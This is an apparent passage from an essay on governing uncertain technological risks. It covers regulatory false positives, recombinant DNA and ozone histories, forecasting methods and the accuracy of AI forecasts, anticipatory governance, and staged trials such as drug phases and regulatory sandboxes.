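The review doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It doesn't count unresolved cases as false positives, but they haven't been shown to be real risks either. If regulators had acted in all 32 and the risks had all proved imaginary, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. It is also very hard to show that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

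A study of regulators can reasonably leave out alarms that led to no regulation, but these alarms can still hurt people. British parents vaccinated fewer children because of the false claim about MMR and autism, even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the review for using questionable criteria to call highly uncertain risks "real". Even when a risk is real, regulating it may cost more than it is worth.

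The list also isn't a random sample of warnings, so it can't show how often warnings are right. Most of the cases came from four works, by authors who were looking for overreactions. Critics have no reason to list warnings that everyone accepts, so the sample probably contains too few of those. It also leaves out needless rules that nobody complained about and products that companies never developed because they expected regulators to object. The review does establish that many well-known examples of false alarms were not false alarms.

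### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, new methods made it much easier to combine DNA from different species.

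In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and combining bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the potential danger. Scientists generally observed the moratorium.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely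 to survive outside the laboratory.

Researchers then tested whether the danger was real. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. In a maximum-security laboratory, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into these bacteria and gave them to mice. The mice either did not become infected or became infected far less easily than they would have from the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules at the end of the 1970s, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

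The warning was based almost entirely on theory and analogy. Laboratory tests and several years of uneventful research later led to the decision to relax the rules. Scientists learned a great deal about the danger without anyone suffering the harm they feared.

They also learned that they had probably overestimated the risk. The early rules arguably fit Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false positive, yet they aren't among the 88 cases, which is another sign that the list is incomplete. The mistake did fairly little harm because the full moratorium lasted only about seven months and officials could loosen the rules as evidence came in, but some research on cancer viruses was delayed for years.

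### The ozone layer

Midgley also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced toxic and flammable gases in refrigerators and later served as propellants in spray cans. CFCs were so stable that they seemed harmless. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured a CFC in the air over the Atlantic and found that the atmosphere held about as much of it as industry had ever released.

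The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland wondered what would eventually happen to these gases. In a paper in *Nature* in June 1974, they argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom would then destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

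ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can start again and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone from CFCs when Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975 and the US government banned most of them in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar action. Spray cans were easy to ban because manufacturers had cheap substitutes, but other uses of CFCs continued to grow.

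Theory was much less reliable about the size of the damage. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate was only 2 to 4 per cent, which weakened the case for stricter limits.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles that form in the extreme cold above Antarctica. The European Environment Agency calls the discovery "essentially serendipitous", since it came from research with another purpose.

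Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators relied mainly on the theory that CFCs would gradually deplete ozone worldwide. But the hole had made the public more worried, and it is hard to say whether governments would have agreed to such large cuts without it. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica soon provided strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, and in the early 1990s governments strengthened the treaty to end nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996.

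Scientists had therefore used theory to identify the cause of the damage 11 years before the hole was reported, and that theory justified the first restrictions. Observations showed that the damage was faster and more severe than the models predicted. Waiting for those observations before acting would have been risky because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly even after emissions stop. Most of the harm to people would also have come later, as skin cancers and cataracts. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs since 1987 has prevented 20 million cases of skin cancer and 130 million of cataracts. Critics were still calling ozone depletion a false alarm in 1994, but it is one of the 28 real risks on Hansen and Tickner's list.

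## Foresight methods and anticipatory governance

Molina and Rowland discovered the threat to the ozone layer because they wondered what eventually happened to CFCs. Governments, companies and researchers have developed more systematic ways of looking ahead, so that warnings depend less on somebody's curiosity. Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge still applies to these methods, and most of them aim for something more modest, such as a list of dangers worth watching or a probability that people can check later.

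### Technology assessment

A technology assessment answers a policymaker's question with a report on a technology's likely effects and what the government could do about them. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972, was the best-known producer of these reports. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans supervised its work. When a congressional committee asked for a study, OTA staff collected evidence and recruited an advisory panel of experts, companies and other interested groups. Outside reviewers then criticised the drafts. The final report compared several policies but usually didn't recommend one.

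In 1982 the Office of Technology Assessment examined how electronic mail would affect the US Postal Service. It concluded that people could send most of their mail electronically and that the volume of paper mail would probably peak within ten years. The volume peaked in 2006. A postal manager would have done well to prepare for an eventual decline without assuming a date, because relying on the forecast date would have meant cutting capacity much too early.

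The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Republicans had just won control of both chambers and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. Critics also complained that the reports often arrived too late to influence votes. Congress later gave some of the same work to its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office.

### Panels, scenarios and scans

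Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to combine experts' opinions without letting the most forceful person dominate. The experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. An organiser sends them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organiser reports the median answer and the remaining spread.

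In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end. No such attack took place, so nobody knows whether the final answers were more accurate. Experts may move towards the median because they have heard a good argument, or only because they don't want to stand out.

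Scenario planning considers several possible futures instead of trying to find the most likely one. Planners pick a few important uncertainties, write a story about each way they could turn out, and check which plans would work in all the stories. The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s its planners described a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. When this happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about what to do, according to Pierre Wack, who led the planning team.

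A scenario usually has no probability attached, so nobody can score it. Its details can also mislead people. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone. But the forecasters gave it more than three times the probability, presumably because the invasion made the story easier to believe.

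Horizon scanning is a broader search for early signs of change. Participants look through research papers, news and patents, and a panel scores each item for novelty and importance to produce a short list of issues that deserve more attention. The ecologist William Sutherland and colleagues have run a scan for nature conservation every year. Ten years after the first scan, reviewers judged that five of its 15 issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had produced the greatest effects, while a few others had not materialised. This is a good result for a list that takes few resources to make and commits nobody to anything. But some of the same people made the list and reviewed it, and reviewing the list doesn't show how many important issues the panel missed.

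### Forecasting tournaments and the Brier score

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, as the economist Tim Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Over the next two decades Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts and found that on average they did worse than simple statistical rules. In a later tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies, he and his colleagues found that a few people, whom they called superforecasters, were consistently much better than the rest.

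Organisers of a forecasting tournament write questions with a deadline and a clear test of what counts as "yes". Participants give probabilities, which they can usually revise as news arrives. When the deadline passes, the organisers score everyone. The tournament produces a combined forecast for each question and a record of who tends to be right.

The most common scoring method is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

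(p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, one that is certain and wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts on AI gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst. If AI had failed, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007. A single question is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since someone who gives 2.3 per cent to a hundred unrelated events should expect about two of them to happen.

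Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by announcing the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p. Their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Exaggerating to attract attention and hedging to avoid blame both make it worse.

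The score is almost useless for judging forecasts of very rare disasters. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a chance of 1 in 1,000 this year and another says 1 in a million. If nothing happens, their scores differ by only 0.000001, though one thought the catastrophe a thousand times more likely. A record without catastrophes would take centuries to settle their disagreement, for the same reason that fifty years without an accident can't prove that a technology is safe.

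### How accurate are forecasts of technology?

In 2013 Fye and colleagues compared a large set of old technology forecasts with what later happened. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative forecasts, such as those that extended a trend, were more accurate than those based on judgment. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. When forecasters got the timing wrong, they were about as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early.

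Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and much more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. Studies like these require a lot of interpretation, since old forecasts are often vague and researchers have to decide whether a prediction such as "widespread use" came true. Still, they are evidence that forecasts of technology decades ahead have some value.

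Forecasters have tended to underestimate recent progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. These included four on AI capabilities: one on the International Mathematical Olympiad and three on tests of language models, namely MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Across these four questions, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what actually happened, and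 the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

The same people, who had underestimated progress in AI, overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Assuming that all technology arrives sooner than forecasters expect, as the AI results might suggest, would have made the carbon capture forecasts even less accurate.

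The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups easily beat members of the public but failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They would do badly at predicting an abrupt change, which is often what people most want to know about a transformative technology.

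A separate experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023 gave similar results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress on the MATH benchmark fell in the far tail of what forecasters thought possible. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The researchers had learned from errors that were only wrong forecasts and harmed nobody.

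One-year forecasts have a mixed record. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which its own writers later grade. They count 33 of the 69 predictions they made between 2018 and 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The predictions don't include probabilities, so nobody can tell whether getting 48 per cent fully right is a poor record or a good one for deliberately bold claims.

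AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary tournament questions. In an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, still behind the superforecasters, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* A forecaster who always assigned a 68 per cent probability to the correct outcome would score about the same. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

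Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses superforecasters' results from 2024, which must be extrapolated to newer questions. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. However, a tournament in which humans and bots competed in the same season points to a similar conclusion. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

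### Forecasting the effects on society

A forecast that AI will solve Olympiad problems says nothing about whether mathematicians will lose their jobs. Far fewer studies have checked forecasts of effects like these. One exception is a survey in which 421 people forecast both the abilities of AI at the end of 2025 and a few of its consequences. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

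| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
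| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly close. The forecast of revenue was about half the real figure, and the forecast of public concern was too high by a factor of more than three. Participants also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risks to "high", and it did. That rating is the company's judgment of what its models could help someone do, so, like the other quantities forecast, it doesn't measure harm.

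Two questions about society are too few to support a general conclusion, and the participants were mostly people who already expected AI to advance quickly. But there are good reasons to expect social effects to be harder to forecast. Epoch AI points out that forecasters had less data on them to extrapolate. The effects also depend on how customers, voters and governments respond.

Forecasts are also hard to score because warnings that people act on tend to look wrong afterwards. Suppose a forecaster in 1974 had given an 80 per cent chance to a severe loss of ozone worldwide by 2050. Governments then restricted CFCs, partly because of such warnings. If the ozone layer recovers, the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.64, worse than a coin toss, even though it was useful.

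A regulator would do better to ask a conditional question, such as how much ozone will disappear if companies keep making CFCs and how much if they stop. Only one of these things will happen, so nobody can check the other answer directly. Decisions about releasing a technology depend on such questions, but the blogger Scott Alexander, who interviewed staff at the Forecasting Research Institute for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), lists them among the main things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can answer.

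In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100. Optimists and pessimists about human extinction were about equally good at forecasting the near future, so their short-term records gave little basis for choosing between their views of long-term risk.

### Anticipatory governance

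The political scientist David Guston, of Arizona State University, thinks a society can prepare for a technology without forecasts of this kind. He and his colleagues developed anticipatory governance in the 2000s, mainly for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Guston compares anticipation to lifting weights, which builds a general capacity, so people don't need to predict which heavy object they will have to move. A society can likewise practise thinking about new technologies while it can still influence them.

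Anticipatory governance combines three activities: foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working through several plausible futures, often with scenarios, without choosing one as the forecast. Engagement means involving the public early. In 2008, for instance, 74 citizens at six sites in the United States spent a month discussing technologies for enhancing human abilities, most of which didn't yet exist. Integration means that social scientists or philosophers work alongside scientists and engineers during the research, while it is still easy to change direction.

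Erik Fisher, one of Guston's collaborators, tried integration in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He met regularly with researchers, including a graduate student who was making carbon nanotubes, and asked what they were taking into account in their decisions, what else they could do, and what might follow. Fisher reported that these conversations contributed to the choice of a different catalyst, partly because of concerns about health and the environment.

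The laboratory switched to a safer catalyst without waiting for anyone to fall ill and without forecasting the nanotube industry. But the change was small and addressed a familiar kind of hazard, and there was no comparable laboratory without a visitor, so the student might have switched anyway. The example also does not show that integration can reveal effects that depend on millions of users. The designer of an early car engine could not have prevented suburban sprawl by choosing different parts.

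### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks imagining distant futures can do more harm than good. In an earlier essay he criticised a habit he called "if and then". A writer says that *if* a technology becomes possible, *then* it will raise some ethical problem. A few pages later the writer has dropped the "if", and readers are worrying about the problem as though it were coming. Because their attention is limited, they give less of it to problems that already exist.

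Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, separates two things that people call anticipation. One is preparing for events that could happen in the world as it is, as when firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power plant, or learner drivers are taught that a child may follow a ball into the road. The other is imagining a society that a new technology has transformed. The people in that society would have grown up with the technology and might value different things. Nordmann thinks people today can't imagine such a society from the inside, and that judging its technology by today's values is paternalistic.

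He also argues that looking too far ahead can make people miss what is in front of them. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was old, but fracking surprised policymakers because they expected future energy to come from the latest scientific breakthroughs.

Guston says of his own approach that preparation doesn't require prediction. Nordmann agrees, but they disagree about whether people need to imagine possible futures in order to prepare well. Nordmann recommends adaptable institutions, a knowledge of history and a habit of taking nothing for granted. He even accepts imaginary societies, provided that people treat them as proposals to like or dislike and not as places they may be heading. Guston worries about an "ethical ostrich" that hides from the future by concentrating on the present. The philosopher Rebecca Roache similarly argues that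 attention should go where it can do the most good, which may be to an unlikely problem if the stakes are high enough.

Nordmann's argument is strongest for changes in values. Someone in 1990 could have imagined people carrying cameras everywhere, but would have struggled to judge how much people would mind. The argument is much weaker for physical harm. Molina and Rowland weren't preparing for a repeat of an earlier accident, but their warning relied only on chemistry that already applied, and people in any future society would presumably want to avoid skin cancer.

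### Technologies of humility

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, worries more about false precision than about speculation. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), she calls risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and similar predictive methods "technologies of hubris". She thinks they overemphasize what experts can measure, present value judgments as objective, and can't easily accommodate criticism of their starting assumptions. For example, toxicologists have kept refining tests of single chemicals, although people are exposed to many at once.

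She wants governments to supplement these methods with "technologies of humility", which are habits and institutions for dealing with what nobody knows. They would involve the public in four questions:

- *Framing:* what is the technology for, and have officials defined the problem too narrowly?
- *Vulnerability:* who could get hurt, and what about their circumstances makes it harder for them to cope?
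- *Distribution:* who gains and who loses?
- *Learning:* how can people find out what is happening, when the same experience supports several explanations?

These questions would have been useful in some of the cases that governments handled badly. Asking insulation workers about their jobs might have revealed that Britain's 1931 asbestos rules didn't cover them. Jasanoff's last question is also a problem for trial and error. After the Bhopal disaster, the chemical industry learned only the lessons that fitted its existing assumptions. Jasanoff writes that it improved its accounting and its communication about risks, but that nobody developed new methods for assessing what happens when a company moves a hazardous technology to a very different country.

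Jasanoff acknowledges that public participation can come too late, that participants may lack the time or knowledge to contribute, and that greater openness sometimes makes a dispute worse. She says her four questions have "untested force". They are a sensible checklist, but there is no equivalent of the Brier score for measuring whether a government that uses them prevents more harm.

### Invented disasters and insurers' estimates

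*ECHO*, a recent proposal by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, tries to make imagining the harms of AI more systematic. They wrote short stories about biased AI systems in medical diagnosis and hiring, then asked people and a language model which harms could follow for each group involved. Before building anything, a developer could consult the resulting map of harms that people find plausible, but the map doesn't establish whether those harms would occur.

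Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, aim for actual numbers. They start from the problem that nobody can give a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. Their model is an exercise in which the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack. In one case, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI in repeated rounds:

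1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. The organisers combine these estimates with estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. They publish the story and the new total, then start again with another story.

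Each disaster scenario adds its probability multiplied by its damage to the expected loss. If underwriters give an unprecedented event a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and expect it to cost $10 billion, it adds $20 million a year. An analyst who considers only past disasters leaves out the full $20 million, while one who speculates casually and has a one-in-four chance of thinking of the event leaves out $15 million on average.

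The division of labour between the story writers and the underwriters is the best part of the idea. Tversky and Kahneman found that forecasters considered a story more believable when it had more detail, and these stories are deliberately detailed. Underwriters who didn't write a story have less reason to be attached to it and can say that it is extremely unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues hope this would restrain both panic and complacency.

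So far they have tested the proposal only mathematically. Their proof that speculation improves estimates of risk assumes that the speculation adds real information, and the basic version also assumes that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero. If the underwriters put the probability in the example ten times too high, the exercise would add $200 million when the right figure was $20 million, a bigger error than ignoring the event. The paper considers such overestimates but has no data on how common they would be. The Treasury's exercise doesn't supply any, because insurers mainly estimate how much an attack would cost them, not how likely it is. The likelihood is harder to estimate, and nobody can check the estimate for a disaster that has never happened.

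## Keeping trials small, staged and reversible

David Collingridge thought people could neither predict what a technology will do nor safely wait until its harm was obvious. His answer to this dilemma of control was to choose options that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition of these as decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and whose costs are small and easy to eliminate.

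Suppose planners expect a country to need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity in ten years. They could order one large power station, which takes ten years to build, or two 50-megawatt stations every year. If demand stops growing in year four, they can stop ordering small stations, whereas the large one would still be unfinished and producing nothing. But small stations usually cost more per megawatt, so if the forecast was right, the country will have paid extra for flexibility it didn't need.

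Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge regarded as signs of an inflexible technology: a long lead time, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. His advice amounts to a few questions that people can ask about any technology:

- How soon would a mistake show up, and who would be looking for it?
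- How much damage would it do before then?
- How long would it take to put right, and at what cost?
- What could people use instead?

Google's Glass spectacles do well on these questions, since the company discovered its mistake within two years and could simply stop selling them. Leaded petrol does badly because the manufacturers controlled the research and its harm took decades to establish, by which time nearly every car ran on it.

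Croy objects that the answers require the foresight Collingridge thought impossible. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring car exhaust for smog, because nobody knew smog was the problem. Flexibility also costs money, and without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, people can't tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. When a problem is urgent, such as finding a treatment for AIDS, a faster and less flexible approach may be better.

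Collingridge replied that people can judge flexibility from the technology itself. This is partly right, because planners know how long a power station takes to build before they know whether they will need it, so they can at least rank their options by flexibility. But the ranking doesn't tell them how much extra to pay for a more flexible option. Croy suggests a weaker rule, that when people know very little, they should pursue several options and make sure some are easy to correct.

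### Five strategies for dangerous technologies

Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They argue that plain trial and error works when people can bear the errors and find out about them promptly. Four features of environmental hazards can make it fail. A trial may expose everyone on Earth at once, as the use of CFCs did. The effects may be irreversible, or nearly so, as when a polluted aquifer needs centuries to recover. Evidence of harm may take decades to appear. And there may be too many possible hazards to monitor them all.

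They found regulators using five strategies to get round these obstacles:

1. *Protect against the worst outcome.* Designers of early commercial reactors assumed that people and equipment would fail, so they put each reactor inside a building strong enough to contain the worst accident they thought credible.
2. *Err on the side of caution.* The Delaney Clause in US food law banned any additive that caused cancer, however weakly. It proved too strict to apply consistently, because chemists became able to find traces of suspect substances in virtually all food.
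3. *Test the danger.* In the early 1950s engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable. They deliberately let the water boil in small experimental reactors, found that the fear was mistaken, and began designing power stations that worked this way.
4. *Learn from experience.* Several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, another reactor had a similar fault, but the report was lost among the thousands that regulators received. After the accident, the nuclear industry set up an institute to analyse such reports and pass on the lessons.
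5. *Set priorities.* A committee of federal agencies picked out the few chemicals each year that most needed testing.

Ideally, regulators start with strict precautions, then relax or tighten them as they learn more. The rules on recombinant DNA came closest to this ideal. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that this was the easiest case, because scientists could contain the bacteria and safely simulate the worst outcome in a laboratory.

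Precautions can also stop working as a technology grows. By the late 1960s companies were building much larger reactors, and regulators could no longer be sure that the surrounding building would hold if the core melted, so they concentrated on preventing meltdowns. Research on what happens during a meltdown almost stopped, because meltdowns were supposed to be prevented. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, experts commonly assumed that nobody could stop a meltdown once it had started, but the accident suggested that there were several ways to do it.

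When evidence arrives too slowly, people can run several trials at once. The managers of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several methods of enriching uranium at the same time because they couldn't wait to see whether one worked before trying another. This is expensive, and it helps only if the delay comes from trying options one after another. Testing ten insulation materials at once would not have revealed asbestos cancers sooner, because those cancers take decades to develop.

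### Skill or luck?

Morone and Woodhouse asked why these technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States despite so many warnings. They attributed this partly to luck and thought some harm might not have appeared yet, but concluded that sensible regulation had also played a substantial part.

Comparing Three Mile Island with Bhopal suggests that surviving errors matters at least as much as avoiding them, although the two plants differed in many other ways. Both accidents involved a long series of mistakes. At Bhopal, the cooling unit was off (apparently to save money), the spare tank was full, and the pumps were too weak for the water spray to neutralise the gas. Three Mile Island had enough working layers of protection to prevent serious harm to public health.

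The claim that there was no catastrophe is more doubtful. The book is about threats that could kill thousands of people a year, and pollution from coal-fired power stations was already killing that many.

Events since 1986, when the research for the book ended, further test its conclusions. No American reactor accident has killed a member of the public, and recombinant DNA has not caused the epidemics people feared. The book called international cooperation "improbable", but the Montreal Protocol soon proved it wrong. It also suggested that ozone damage might be smaller than scientists had expected, a view soon disproved by the Antarctic ozone hole. Its pessimism about the greenhouse effect was justified, as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen from about 347 parts per million in 1986 to more than 420.

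Skill explains this record better than luck alone, because the successes came where the technology was easiest to control. Reactors and laboratories were few enough to supervise, and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs. Fossil fuels, by contrast, had hundreds of millions of users and no cheap replacement in the 1980s. But five cases are too few to settle the matter, and severe reactor accidents are so rare that forty good years are only weak evidence of skill.

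### How drug trials grow

Medicine has the best-established system of staged trials. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the results of animal studies to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial. The FDA's *Step 3* describes what happens next.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Rarest harm likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Find tolerable doses and immediate side effects | 1 in 33 |
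| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Collect more safety data and plan phase 3 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Find out whether the drug works, and collect most of the safety data | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Monitor safety once the drug is on sale | 1 in 2,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three to groups of 100, 300, 3,000 and 6,000 people, so "likely" means a 95 per cent chance of at least one case. This overstates what the trials can detect, because some participants receive a placebo or an older drug, and a single heart attack wouldn't make anyone suspect the new drug.

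About 70 per cent of drugs in clinical trials move on from phase 1, 33 per cent from phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from phase 3. So of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 77 drop out before a large trial begins, and only six or seven get past phase 3. Many of the drugs that fail are ineffective rather than dangerous, but in either case most are given to no more than a few hundred people.

Some harms still appear only after a drug goes on sale. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons. Less drastic corrections, such as safety alerts, are far more common. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* found that 53 of 185 new medicines approved in the European Union between 2001 and 2010 had prompted a safety alert or a withdrawal in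 at least one of four countries by April 2013.

These figures can be read as failures of testing, because the trials missed or underestimated a risk, or as successes of monitoring, because somebody noticed the risk and the regulator acted. In 2013, for example, the leukaemia drug ponatinib went off sale in the United States because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned two months later because its benefits outweighed the risk for a narrow group of patients, as *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports. Collingridge wanted this kind of quick correction, although it came too late for the patients who had already had clots.

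### Three ways to write a trial into law

In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, the lawyer Matthew Wansley explains why regulators often miss their chance to control a new technology. Before a US agency can make a rule, it must answer objections from the public, estimate the rule's costs and benefits, and be ready to defend it in court. The agency can't do this without evidence, so it waits, and by the time it has enough, lock-in may have removed the political support it needs to act.

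Wansley would let agencies temporarily ban or limit a risky new technology while they run experiments on it, preferably randomised ones. Afterwards the agency would have to start making a permanent rule or lift the restriction. He would apply this to e-cigarettes, for instance, because regulators didn't know whether they helped smokers to quit. An agency could give e-cigarettes to some smokers and not to others, then compare how many stopped smoking. If e-cigarettes turned out to work, some people would have kept smoking while the agency waited for the results.

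A regulatory sandbox is a gentler arrangement in which a firm applies to test a new product on a limited number of customers for a limited time. The regulator supervises the test, agrees on safeguards for the customers and sometimes waives a rule that would hinder it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016, and dozens of countries have copied it.

Under adaptive regulation, the government makes a rule based on what it knows, commits to reviewing it later, and collects evidence for the review. This doesn't necessarily limit who uses a technology, but Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes a version for medicines that does. Regulators would approve a drug earlier but only for certain patients, follow those patients through registries and electronic health records, and then adjust the licence.

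| | Experimental ban | Sandbox | Adaptive regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the test? | The regulator | Mainly the firm | The regulator collects evidence from use |
| What about everyone else? | They can't use the technology, or only within limits | The ordinary rules apply | They can use it under the current rule |
| What happens at the end? | A new rule, or no ban | The firm expands or stops | The regulator keeps or changes the rule |

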